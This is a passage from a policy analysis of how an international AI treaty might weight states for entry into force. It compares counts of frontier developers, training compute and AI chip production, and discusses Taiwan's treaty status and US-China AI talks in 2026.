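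Counting developers can also give both the United States and China a veto at an ordinary threshold. In mid-July 2026, six developers had a model that scored above 50 on the Artificial Analysis index. Four were American (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) and two were Chinese (Moonshot and Z.ai). If each developer counted equally, the United States would have had 67% of the weight and China 33%, so a treaty with a 70% threshold could not have entered into force without both. A treaty that counted chips would need a threshold of about 90% to give both countries a veto, and even then China might not have one.

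But this result depends on how the treaty defines a frontier developer, and on the month in which someone counts.

### How many frontier developers are there?

California's SB 53, a law reproduced in AGORA's database of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A company counts as a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past the compute threshold, so a government could increase its number of developers before any new model existed.

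xAI is the only developer that public estimates clearly place above 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI puts Grok 3 at 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and Grok 4 at 5 × 10²⁶, but has no figure for most recent Claude and Gemini models. The five American developers with the most chips could each finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in less than a week, so all five have probably done so. Epoch AI's estimates for Chinese models from 2025 are much lower, such as about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Some Chinese developer may have passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 without publishing a figure, but none is known to have done so, which would leave China with a weight of zero.

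A treaty could instead count developers whose best model is within a set distance of the world's best. In July the top score on the Artificial Analysis index was 60, so a ten-point limit would have counted the six companies above, compared with two in early June. Google was not among the six in July, but its Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on 28 October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

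Revisions to the tests can matter as much as new models. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of its index with several harder or private tests. On the old version, the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) had trailed the leader by 3 points. On the new version, the gap was 12 points, and the best such model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose parameters Moonshot had promised but not yet released. A cutoff ten points below the leader would therefore have included a Chinese developer under the old tests but none under the new ones. Three weeks later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points higher than its predecessor and still came second (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). That put the top score at 62 or more, and Moonshot's October score at least 16 points behind.

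Chinese negotiators would have good reasons to reject this index. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the index consists mainly of English text. One test of office work makes up 15% of the score, and all the models that grade that test come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Measuring the distance in time would at least avoid the problem of changing scales. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. If the treaty counted every developer that had matched the world's best model of a year earlier, it would usually include at least one from China, but with a six-month limit it would often include none.

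Published safety policies are another possible test. These documents set out which dangerous abilities a company looks for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. METR's 2025 review of such policies covered twelve companies, nine of them American (counting Google DeepMind) and one each from Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The twelve included Magic, a small start-up that makes coding tools, but no Chinese company. More companies have probably published policies since, partly because SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. Under this test, however, a government could increase its weight by ordering more companies to publish policies, and a reckless company with no policy would not be counted.

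The loosest definition of a frontier developer would favour China most. Stanford HAI lists twenty organisations that released notable AI models in 2025, which include models with many citations or historical importance. Ten of the organisations are in mainland China, eight in the United States, one in Hong Kong and one in South Korea. Several are universities, and few people would call all twenty frontier developers. Still, the list shows that China has many capable organisations besides its leading developers. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a commission that advises the US Congress, likewise describes a number of organisations near the frontier in both China and the United States.

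| Definition | United States | China | Elsewhere | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP (SB 53) | probably 5 | none known | none known | 0% |
| Within 10 points of the best model, July 2026 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 33% |
| Within 10 points, October 2026 | at least 3 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Within 12 points, October 2026 | at least 3 | 1 | 0 | at most 25% |
| Published a safety policy, 2025 | 9 | 0 | 3 | 0% |
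| Released a notable model, 2025 | 8 | 10 | 2 | 50% |

On the July capability count, China's share of developers was more than three times its 10% share of chips. On the loosest count, it would be five times its chip share. With a 55% threshold, the loosest definition of "frontier" would give China a veto, while most of the others would let the United States bring the treaty into force alone. Negotiators arguing over the definition would therefore be arguing over which country gets such power.

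### Companies that are hard to place

Google DeepMind is as hard to assign to a state in a count of developers as in a count of training runs, because it has its headquarters in London and an American parent company. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were the only developers that met the ten-point line in October, crediting DeepMind to Britain would give Britain a third of the total weight, enough to veto entry into force at a threshold of 70%.

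Britain could order DeepMind's staff in London to stop work, but Google could carry on in California, where DeepMind also has researchers. The US government can give orders to the parent company, which controls both offices. It therefore seems right to count DeepMind as American under a treaty that limits training runs. Britain has a better claim if the treaty limits what researchers may work on, since many of DeepMind's researchers live there.

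The split between headquarters and production that Liu and Turobov found in the AI supply chain also applies to developers. Since OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, a country could host much of the hardware a leading developer uses and get no weight for it.

Liu and Turobov also have a counting rule that a treaty could borrow, which credits a country only once when several of its firms supply the same thing. Applied to frontier developers, the rule would give the United States and China one unit each, however many developers they have. Mergers inside a country would then change nothing, but the treaty would in effect count the states that have at least one frontier developer.

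Europe would get little weight, as the case of Mistral, the leading French developer, shows. Raschka (2026), in a gallery of model designs, records a score of 26 for Mistral Large 4 on the new Artificial Analysis index. That is 32 points below the leader in October. A threshold low enough to include Mistral would also include DeepSeek and Z.ai, which both scored 32, and very likely other Chinese companies. Any definition that gave France a unit would therefore give China several.

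SpaceX's takeover of xAI is a simpler case because it did not change the number of frontier developers in the United States. Both companies are American, and only xAI was training frontier models. The takeover does matter for SB 53's revenue test, under which an AI developer inside SpaceX can qualify as large because of revenue from rocket launches and satellite internet.

State laboratories may publish nothing, and testers can score only the models they can access. Artificial Analysis tested Gemini 4 Carbon while Google was still offering it only to selected users, but a military laboratory is unlikely to allow that. A government that kept its laboratory secret would lose a unit of weight, which it may consider a small loss. SB 53 would be a poor guide to covering state laboratories, since its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. Public universities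 are also difficult to count, though less so. Epoch AI lists both Z.ai and Tsinghua University as developers of GLM-4.6, and the treaty would have to say whether they count as one developer or two.

Developers of open-weight models can't take them back after release. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. A country with enough chips but no frontier developer can therefore run models only a few months behind the frontier, and the developer's home government can't stop it. Counting developers misses such countries, which is a serious problem for a treaty on how people use AI. It matters less for a treaty on training, because the next model still has to come from a developer that some government can regulate.

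### One unit for every company

Stanford HAI credits OpenAI with 19 notable models in 2025 and Moonshot with three. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 120 times as much computation to train as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. A count of developers would still add one for each of these companies, much as the Cape Town Agreement counts a trawler and a factory ship as one vessel each.

Counting each developer equally is easier to defend than it looks, because a small company can build a very capable model. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, came within three points of the leader in July. A government that mainly fears what the best model can do has almost as much reason to want the treaty to cover Moonshot as OpenAI. This argument fails if the government is concerned about how many copies of a model a country can run, since that depends on chips.

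The count also changes in large steps, because each of the six developers makes up 17% of the total. The next table starts from the July list and makes one change at a time.

| Change to the July 2026 list | United States | China | Elsewhere | Who must ratify at T = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 33% | 0% | both |
| Moonshot and Z.ai merge | 80% | 20% | 0% | United States alone |
| Google reaches the line | 71% | 29% | 0% | United States alone |
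| Moonshot moves to Singapore | 67% | 17% | 17% | United States and either of the others |
| Z.ai splits into two developers | 57% | 43% | 0% | both |

China would lose its veto in three of the four cases, although a merger or a change of headquarters does not necessarily change what anyone can build. A business failure could instead give China a veto. With a threshold of 65%, the four American developers in July would have been enough to bring the treaty into force. If one of them had failed, the United States' share would have been 60%, and the treaty could not have entered into force without China.

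Such changes would not be rare, because the top-ranked model is replaced often. On Epoch AI's capability index, GPT-4 led for about a year after March 2023, but no model since has led for much more than three months. Each time a new leader raises the top score, a threshold set at a fixed distance below it rises too, and a developer that has done nothing wrong can fall below the threshold.

Governments could also change the count deliberately. A developer would lose little by splitting in two, because both halves could keep a copy of the same model. A partial solution is to count affiliates as one developer, using SB 53's definition, which covers companies that control one another or have the same controller. That rule would be hard to apply to China, where the state owns or influences many companies. If government control made companies affiliates, all of China's state-controlled developers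 would count as one. If it didn't, a government could set up as many developers as it liked.

Open-weight models make it even cheaper to create a developer. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 in the summer, nine points below the leader, and anyone could download it. A company in Malta could have adjusted it slightly, renamed it and qualified under a rule that counts developers whose models score within ten points of the leader. SB 53 would exclude that company because it counts only developers that used the required amount of training computation themselves. But a treaty with that condition would again depend on training figures that companies keep secret.

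Moving a real headquarters is harder, though companies do it. Manus, a maker of AI agents founded in China, moved to Singapore in 2025, but it would not have counted as a frontier developer because it built its product on other companies' models. A company like Moonshot would have to relocate its researchers or lose them, and Beijing could try to stop the move. A developer is therefore harder to move than a ship's registration, but probably easier to move than a large data centre.

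### Size cut-offs and revenue

Supporters of counting developers could answer most of these objections by also measuring developers' size. SB 53 already separates developers into two tiers by revenue, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the revenue threshold directs compliance toward the largest companies. A similar threshold in a treaty would exclude the Maltese company and most shell companies.

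A revenue cut-off would leave two sharp thresholds instead of one. A developer with $499 million in revenue would not count, while one with $501 million would count as much as Google. Affiliates' revenue is included, so Alibaba would qualify easily because of its online shopping business, while an independent company with a better model might not. Developers that give their models away would be especially likely to fall short, and a government laboratory would not qualify because it has no revenue.

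Weighting each developer by revenue removes the sharp cutoff, but the weights then depend heavily on which revenue is counted. Suppose that Arden has one developer, which earns $30 billion from AI and belongs to an advertising group with total revenue of $400 billion. Corvia has two independent developers that earn $5 billion each. A simple count of developers gives Corvia 67% of the weight. Weighting by AI revenue gives it 25%, and weighting by the whole group's revenue gives it about 2%. AI revenue is the most sensible of the three measures, but a company that puts an AI model into its search engine has no obvious way to work out how much of its advertising income comes from the model.

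Weighting developers by revenue would lose the main advantage of a simple count, which is that anyone can check a list of six names. Checking revenue requires audited accounts from private companies in rival countries, converted into one currency. Revenue also measures commercial success, which is only loosely related to danger. Drafters who want to give larger developers more weight would do better to count the chips each one uses, although private rental contracts make it hard to attribute chips to users.

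SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer every year from January 2027, and to prefer definitions that outsiders can verify. California can amend its law, but changing a treaty's definition during ratification would change who had a veto after some governments had already joined. Drafters could avoid this by freezing the list of developers, but the weights would then depend on the date they chose. A list frozen in early June 2026 would have contained only Anthropic and OpenAI, while one frozen six weeks later would have given China a third of the weight.

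## Should states be weighted by the AI chips they manufacture?

A treaty could weight each state by its share of the AI chips produced in a year. Frontier developers can merge, split or fall behind within months, but nearly all of them depend on chips from the same few factories. The treaty would have to define what producing a chip means, because no state makes one alone. Huawei designed its leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, in China, but a teardown that Epoch AI cites found processor dies from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. The chip could add to the weight of any of the three, depending on which step the treaty counts.

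### From design to server

American companies design most AI chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* credits Nvidia with about half of the chips sold by the end of 2025 and over 66% of the computing capacity in use. Google, Amazon and AMD supplied most of the rest. For 2026, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to supply 23 million H100e and Huawei 880,000. It credits Huawei with about 80% of China's AI compute production, which implies about 1.1 million H100e from all Chinese designers. If Nvidia supplies two thirds of the world's new capacity, Chinese companies will have designed about 3% of that capacity and American companies nearly all the rest.

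A chip factory needs lithography machines to print a design onto silicon wafers. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that makes EUV machines. Factories also need hundreds of other tools, many of them from American and Japanese companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron. Counting all chipmaking equipment would therefore spread the weight much more widely than counting only EUV machines.

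Logic fabrication produces the part of the chip that does the arithmetic. TSMC makes nearly all of the world's leading AI logic, mostly in Taiwan. But its most advanced factories mainly serve other industries. Epoch AI finds that the four big American AI chip designers used only about 12% of advanced logic output in 2025, and much of the rest went into phones, PCs and networking equipment. A treaty that counted factory capacity instead of finished AI chips would therefore mostly count capacity used for other products.

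High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the logic in an AI chip and feeds it data. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron, make most of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that memory made up about two thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components in late 2025, up from roughly half in early 2024.

Packaging joins the logic and the memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring. TSMC dominates this step too. Stanford HAI also lists ASE, another Taiwanese company, and the American company Amkor among the firms that package and test chips.

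Finally, manufacturers mount the packaged chips on boards and build the boards into servers for data-centre racks, as IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* describes. Figures for each country's share of AI server manufacturing are hard to find. The credit insurer Atradius ranks China, Hong Kong, Taiwan, Singapore and South Korea as the largest exporters of "AI-enabling goods", but that category covers far more than servers.

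| Step counted | State with the most weight | Approximate share | Indispensable at T = 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | United States | 97% of computing power in 2026 | United States |
| EUV lithography machines | Netherlands | 100% | Netherlands |
| Logic fabrication | Taiwan | nearly all | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | two of the three main makers | probably South Korea |
| Advanced packaging | Taiwan | nearly all | Taiwan |
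| Server assembly | unclear | no good figures | unclear |

Most of these choices would also let one state bring the treaty into force alone, unless the treaty required a minimum number of states. For example, the Netherlands could do so if the treaty counted EUV machines.

Drafters could try to combine the steps by weighting each state by its share of the component cost. If South Korean companies make three quarters of the memory, and memory is two thirds of the cost, South Korea gets half of the total weight. Taiwan gets at most a third for logic and packaging. The Netherlands gets nothing for its lithography machines, and the United States gets nothing for Nvidia's designs, because neither are components.

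Even six steps simplify the AI supply chain, which Liu and Turobov divide into 137 elements in 14 layers, including materials such as helium. The United States and China are active in most or all of the layers, while many other countries appear in only one or two. Counting the whole chain would therefore favour the United States and China, but a treaty could favour almost any country by counting only one step.

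### What a coalition of producers could do

A state that makes AI chips can influence where new ones go. Taiwan, for example, could stop a shipment to Texas. This influence matters because, at recent growth rates, chips less than a year old make up more than half of the world's computing capacity. But a producing state has little control over chips it has already delivered, so Taiwan can't switch off the processors that arrived in Texas last year.

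The MIRI Technical Governance Team relies on this kind of control to answer a common objection to its proposed halt on superintelligence, that countries outside the agreement would carry on. The team argues that because few companies can perform each step of production, other countries would find it virtually impossible to make state-of-the-art AI hardware if the United States, China and their close allies joined. The coalition would refuse to sell outsiders chips or the machines for making them. It would also monitor how its own chips were used, so that outsiders could not rent them through the cloud, and forbid its citizens to help with banned research abroad.

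Outsiders' existing chips would eventually break down or become obsolete. States that joined would get access to supervised computing for approved uses, while those that stayed out would face trade restrictions and, in extreme cases, sabotage of their projects. The team concludes that the agreement could still work with partial adoption, provided that the right states adopt it. A threshold based on chip production could test whether they have. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) similarly would have the United States, China and any other country with advanced chip manufacturing negotiate the agreement.

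The weakness of weighting states by chip production is that it ignores the chips they already have. Scher and colleagues, who work on the same team, reject monitoring only new chips because "risk derives from the absolute number of unmonitored chips", not from their share of the total. In its reply to the objection, the team also says it is vital that countries with very large numbers of chips join. A production threshold would not ensure this, because the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could meet almost any threshold while China stayed out with nearly two million H100e, including smuggled chips.

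Waiting for those chips to wear out may not help much. Epoch AI found that developers typically stopped using a leading chip for frontier models about four years after its release. They did so mainly because better chips had become available, and a country under embargo would have good reason to keep its old ones running. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two thirds each year. After four years at that rate, a training run for the same capability would need one eighty-first as much computation. Even if three quarters of an outsider's chips had failed by then, the rest could complete about twenty times as many such runs in a year as the full stock could at the start.

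MIRI's proposal bans the research behind such improvements for this reason. Outsiders would not obey the ban, but they would have fewer researchers and less hardware for experiments. The team thinks a state with little compute would need many years of algorithmic improvements to cancel out the coalition's advantage. This is plausible for a country with a few thousand chips, but much less plausible for China.

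### How much China can make

American and allied export controls on China have already partly tested the coalition argument. They have severely limited Chinese production of AI chips but have not stopped it. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and no more than 6% even at the extremes of its estimates.

One reason is that Huawei's chips are much weaker than Nvidia's. Huawei's manufacturing partner, SMIC, can't buy EUV machines, and SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre. TSMC's process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. The Ascend 950, Huawei's most powerful chip of 2026, performs roughly half as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

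Huawei also makes fewer chips, about 1.5 million in 2026 against Nvidia's 5.9 million, mainly because it is short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls cut off the supply, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its remaining share in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that half of Huawei's chips that year use slower, more ordinary memory, about 510,000 depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM, and only 240,000 use HBM made in China. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

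Smuggling more memory would raise Huawei's output, but not enough to catch up with Nvidia. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory in 2028 as its Chinese suppliers provided, its output would still be about 11% of Nvidia's. Even in an optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, while Nvidia makes nearly 100 million in 2028. Huawei plans to stack layers of logic to get around its lack of better chipmaking machines, but the first AI chip built this way is not due until 2030.

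These estimates support the coalition argument if the aim is to keep China from winning a race, but much less if it is to keep every outsider below a fixed limit. The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM come to about 120,000 H100e. Running for 100 days at 40% of their rated speed, they could perform about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 400 times the limit on training runs that Scher and colleagues propose. Real performance would probably be worse. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, it could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Even so, the chips could fall far short of this estimate and still exceed the limit.

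Weighting by production would therefore give almost no weight to a country that could break the treaty's central rule with its own chips. If chips are credited to the country that designs them, China has 3% of output and would have a veto only if the threshold were above 97%. China's share also depends on the unit. Of the chips that Nvidia and Huawei make in 2026, Huawei makes 20% by number but less than 4% by computing power.

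### Slow factories and sudden shocks

Chip factories take years to build, so shares of chip production are harder to manipulate than counts of developers or training runs. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020, and its American expansion began operating in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. A government is therefore unlikely to build enough factories to gain a veto while other parliaments debate ratification. Scher and colleagues think that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed.

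Shares of memory production could change faster. Epoch AI uses estimates in which CXMT, China's largest memory maker, expands its monthly HBM production twentyfold, from 5,000 wafers at the end of 2025 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. However, CXMT is starting from very little, and its foreign rivals are expanding too.

Export controls can change the figures much more abruptly. Samsung shipped an estimated seven million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, according to Epoch AI, and new American rules then effectively closed that market. Controls on memory and machinery reduce what Chinese factories can make, while controls on finished chips mostly affect where chips end up, so they would change shares of the installed stock more than shares of production. American policy on finished chips has also reversed quickly. Washington restricted Nvidia's H20,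 a chip for the Chinese market, in April 2025 and partly relaxed its rules later that year, according to Epoch AI. McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that on 8 December the Trump administration announced plans to approve sales of the much stronger H200.

China can also disrupt supply in ways that a count of chips would not measure. It cut off shipments of rare earth minerals and magnets to the United States during the dispute over controls. SemiAnalysis reports that the US commerce secretary said Washington had to let Nvidia resume sales to China to restart those shipments.

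A war or blockade around Taiwan would distort the weights the most. Suppose that of every 100 units of AI logic, factories in Taiwan make 90, American factories 5, Chinese factories 3 and all others 2. If the Taiwanese factories stop, the total falls to 10 units. The United States then has 50% of the weight and China 30%, so with a threshold of 75%, each could block the treaty's entry into force without making any more chips. China would have little reason to welcome such a disruption, since Epoch AI estimates that its economy is 2.7 times as exposed to shocks in the chip supply as the American one. Drafters could soften such jumps by averaging production over several years, or prevent them by basing the weights on a past date.

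New plants in Arizona could cause the same problem more slowly. If TSMC moved 30 of its 90 units there, a rule that counted production by territory would give the United States 35% of the weight, enough for a veto if entry into force required 75%. Under a rule based on the manufacturer's headquarters, the move would not change the weights. Territory seems the better choice, as with data centres, because the local government can inspect or close a factory. But a processor made in Arizona may still have to go to Taiwan for packaging, so the treaty would also have to define which step completes a chip. Memory is so scarce that large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines. If an American company paid for a factory in South Korea, both governments could have a claim to count its output.

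### Company accounts and customs codes

Production is easier to measure than training runs because so few companies are involved. TSMC, ASML and the three big memory makers are publicly traded and must publish audited accounts. But those accounts mainly report revenue and other financial figures, which can be a poor guide to the number of chips made. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) relays a report that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise by 60% in 2026, from $7.5 billion to $12 billion. On Epoch AI's estimates, the number of chips it makes rises by nearly 90%.

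Component deliveries provide a second check on claims about chip production. Nvidia's B300 contains 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so if memory makers delivered 288 million gigabytes, Nvidia could have built at most a million B300s. A government that claimed two million would have to explain where the rest of the memory came from. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* lists cross-checks of this kind among the uses of its data, which track logic, memory and packaging for each quarter of 2024 and 2025. Memory and packaging are more useful for this than logic, because few other products need them and the four American designers used over 90% of the world's supply of both in 2025.

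The component data leave out Chinese designers, and the estimates for China are much rougher. Epoch AI estimated how much HBM was smuggled into China by looking for unusual jumps in the monthly revenue of two Samsung distributors and assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte, and it describes the result as highly speculative. Such errors matter less for production than for the installed stock, where smuggled chips could decide whether China had a veto. Epoch AI puts China at about 3% of production, and if China made two or three times as much, it would still be far from a veto at any ordinary threshold.

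Trade statistics are a less neutral alternative than they appear, because the UN's trade database, UN Comtrade, doesn't list Taiwan, the most important producer, by name. It records Taiwan's trade under "Other Asia, not elsewhere specified" (code 490) and does not include it in China's. In principle, that code can also contain trade of other Asian territories that a reporting country has not named. The World Bank's *Other Asia, nes Trade at a Glance* shows $474.6 billion of exports under the label in 2024. UNCTAD, another UN body, publishes a separate *General Profile* for Taiwan under the name "China, Taiwan Province of". Negotiators could get more detailed figures from Taiwan's own statistics or from American ones. The US-Taiwan Business Council's *How to Locate Taiwan Trade Data?* (2026) recommends both.

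Exports are also a poor measure of production. They omit chips that stay in the country that made them, and they can count the same processor twice, first when it leaves Taiwan and again when it leaves Malaysia inside a server. In Atradius's ranking, the Netherlands is only the eleventh-largest exporter of AI-enabling goods, although no other country can supply EUV machines.

### Can Taiwan's output count?

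An entry-into-force clause normally counts states that have deposited a ratification, and the UN Secretary-General is the depositary for many of the largest treaties. In 1971 the UN General Assembly recognised the People's Republic as the only lawful representative of China, and the Secretary-General has since turned away treaty documents from Taiwan. In 2007, for example, the UN returned Taiwan's accession to the convention on discrimination against women. Taiwan later wrote that convention into its own law, but voluntary steps like this would not count toward a treaty's threshold.

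A treaty that weighted states by logic fabrication could not enter into force without Taiwan, which would be unable to ratify it. If Taiwan's factories made 90% of the world's AI logic, ratification by every UN member would supply only 10% of the total weight.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) solved a very similar problem in the 1990s. Its Information Technology Agreement abolished tariffs on a range of products that included chips and chipmaking equipment. Under the WTO's *Ministerial Declaration on Trade in Information Technology Products* (1996), the cuts would take effect once participants with about 90% of world trade in those products had accepted. The agreement was open to WTO members and to any "State or separate customs territory" in the process of joining. Taiwan signed as the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu, five years before it became a WTO member.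 Participants sent their acceptances to the WTO's director-general, so the UN had no role in the process.

The WTO's secretariat calculated the percentage from the latest available data, and participants could go ahead even if it was somewhat below 90%. They did not need this exception. The WTO's *Agreement on the Implementation of the Ministerial Declaration* (1997) records that the 25 approved tariff schedules covered more than 92% of the trade. When governments later extended the agreement to 201 more products, they again required 90%. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Another Good Day for Trade as Taiwan Gives Approval to ITA Expansion* called Taiwan's approval an important step toward that figure.

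The WTO's 1996 Information Technology Agreement is the closest precedent for weighting by chip production, and it shows that an agreement can count Taiwan toward a weighted threshold without calling it a state. But China was not yet a WTO member in 1996, and the WTO's founding agreement already allowed customs territories to join. China would examine the wording much more closely in a security treaty that it was helping to negotiate.

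Pacific fisheries treaties include Taiwan in another way, which China has accepted. The convention behind the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission, with New Zealand as its depositary, lets a "fishing entity" agree in writing to be bound by its rules. Taiwan takes part in the commission's decisions as Chinese Taipei, alongside China, and has a similar arrangement in the South Pacific. An AI treaty could create a similar category for a "chipmaking entity". However, a fishing entity can agree to be bound by the western Pacific convention only after the convention has entered into force, and only states count towards its entry into force. Drafters would have to change those rules for Taiwan's chip output to count towards an AI treaty's entry into force.

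Scher and colleagues suggest instead that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the principles of an AI treaty and open its chip plants to inspection, as it has done with its nuclear facilities. Taiwan considers itself bound by the principles of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects its facilities under a three-way agreement with the United States. The government in Taipei ratified the nuclear treaty in 1970, while it still held China's UN seat, although Scher and colleagues describe Taiwan as never having signed it. Taiwan therefore had an existing nuclear commitment to continue, but it would have no such commitment for AI.

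Drafters could also leave Taiwan out of the total or credit its output to another state. Leaving it out has the same effect on the shares as a blockade. With the invented figures above, the total falls from 100 units to 10, and China's 3 units rise from 3% of the weight to 30%. A 75% threshold would then apply to states that together make a tenth of the world's AI logic.

Crediting Taiwan's output to China would let Beijing bring the treaty into force alone at any threshold up to 93%, even though it doesn't control Taiwan's factories. Taipei and Washington would never agree to that. Crediting the output to the United States because American companies design most of the chips would in practice weight states by chip design rather than manufacturing. Beijing would also object to any wording that treated Taiwan's factories as American.

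A separate undertaking is the most workable of these options. The treaty's threshold would be based on something other than fabrication, and Taipei would promise in a parallel document to follow the rules on chip production. The treaty's entry into force could depend on that promise, but this would give Taipei a veto over an agreement it was not allowed to join, which Beijing would probably reject. Inspection would also be difficult. The nuclear arrangement relies on an international agency and the United States, but if China had restrained its own developers, it would probably want its own inspectors inside TSMC's plants.

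## Which quantity would the United States, China and other states accept?

No government appears to have taken a public position on how to weight states in an AI treaty. The preferences described below are therefore inferences from the shares each quantity would give these states and from what they have done about chips, AI companies and earlier agreements. The table gives approximate shares.

| State or group | Chips installed | Training compute | Frontier developers, July 2026 | AI logic chips made |
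|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | largest share, no reliable figure | 67% | small, but 97% by design |
| China | about 10% | most of the rest | 33% | about 3% |
| Taiwan | no separate figure | almost none | 0% | nearly all |
| South Korea | no separate figure | almost none | 0% | small, but probably most of the memory |
| European Union | under 5% | almost none | 0% | almost none, but all EUV machines |
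| Gulf states | no separate figure | almost none | 0% | none |
| All others | 18%, including the four rows above | almost none | 0% | small |

Most of the figures for installed chips come from Epoch AI's customs estimate. The figure for the European Union comes from *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the Japanese bank MUFG. The newsletter also gives the United States 75% and China 15%. At a threshold of 88%, China needs more than 12% for a veto, so it would have one using MUFG's figure but not using Epoch AI's.

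If the treaty counts installed chips, the United States can meet a 55% threshold alone and has a veto at any threshold above 28%, while China has a veto only above about 90%. Counting developers on the July list gives both countries a veto at 70%, but China's share ranges from zero to half depending on the definition. Counting training compute might give China a veto at 75%, though nobody outside the companies could prove it. Counting logic chips would make the treaty depend on Taiwan, which can't ratify an ordinary UN treaty.

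### Leverage, scrutiny and blame

A government with a large share can hold up the treaty, and other states may offer it something in return for ratifying. After the United States withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty could not enter into force without Russia. Russia ratified it six months after the European Union agreed to terms for Russian membership of the World Trade Organization, and many observers believed that the two decisions were part of a bargain.

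A large share also has drawbacks for the state that holds it. Other governments will want to see the figures behind it, and generals and company lawyers would rather keep data on chips or training runs private. If the same figures set each member's dues, a larger share also means higher dues. And if a state with 72% of the weight stays out, it will be visibly responsible for every month the treaty is delayed, while a state with 1% can stay out for years and hardly anyone will notice.

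A veto is also less useful than it looks, because no treaty binds a state that has not ratified it. The United States can avoid being bound by an AI treaty simply by not ratifying it, so a veto adds only the power to stop other states from binding one another. A government that wants to ratify benefits more from its rival's veto than from its own. If the treaty cannot enter into force without China, the United States can ratify first and have almost no obligations until China ratifies too. By this reasoning, each power should want a quantity that gives the other a veto. Counting installed chips gives the United States a veto at any threshold above 28%, which protects China, but it gives China a veto, which would protect the United States, only above about 90%.

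That argument may be too subtle to work in domestic politics. An American senator would find it hard to praise a Chinese veto, and a Chinese official would find it at least as hard to explain why the United States deserved seven times China's weight.

### What Trump and Xi have put in writing

The current talks on AI between the United States and China are only a few months old. During President Trump's visit to China in May 2026, he and President Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first session took place in September as part of the two countries' regular trade consultations, as China's commerce ministry announced in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

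Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments published lists of what they had agreed. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has one item on AI. It sets up a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House list has the same two commitments but uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Berkowitz adds that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Wu (2026), in the Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set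 up a new AI safety*, found no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the working groups could keep problems from escalating.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they nevertheless agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into how to define it.

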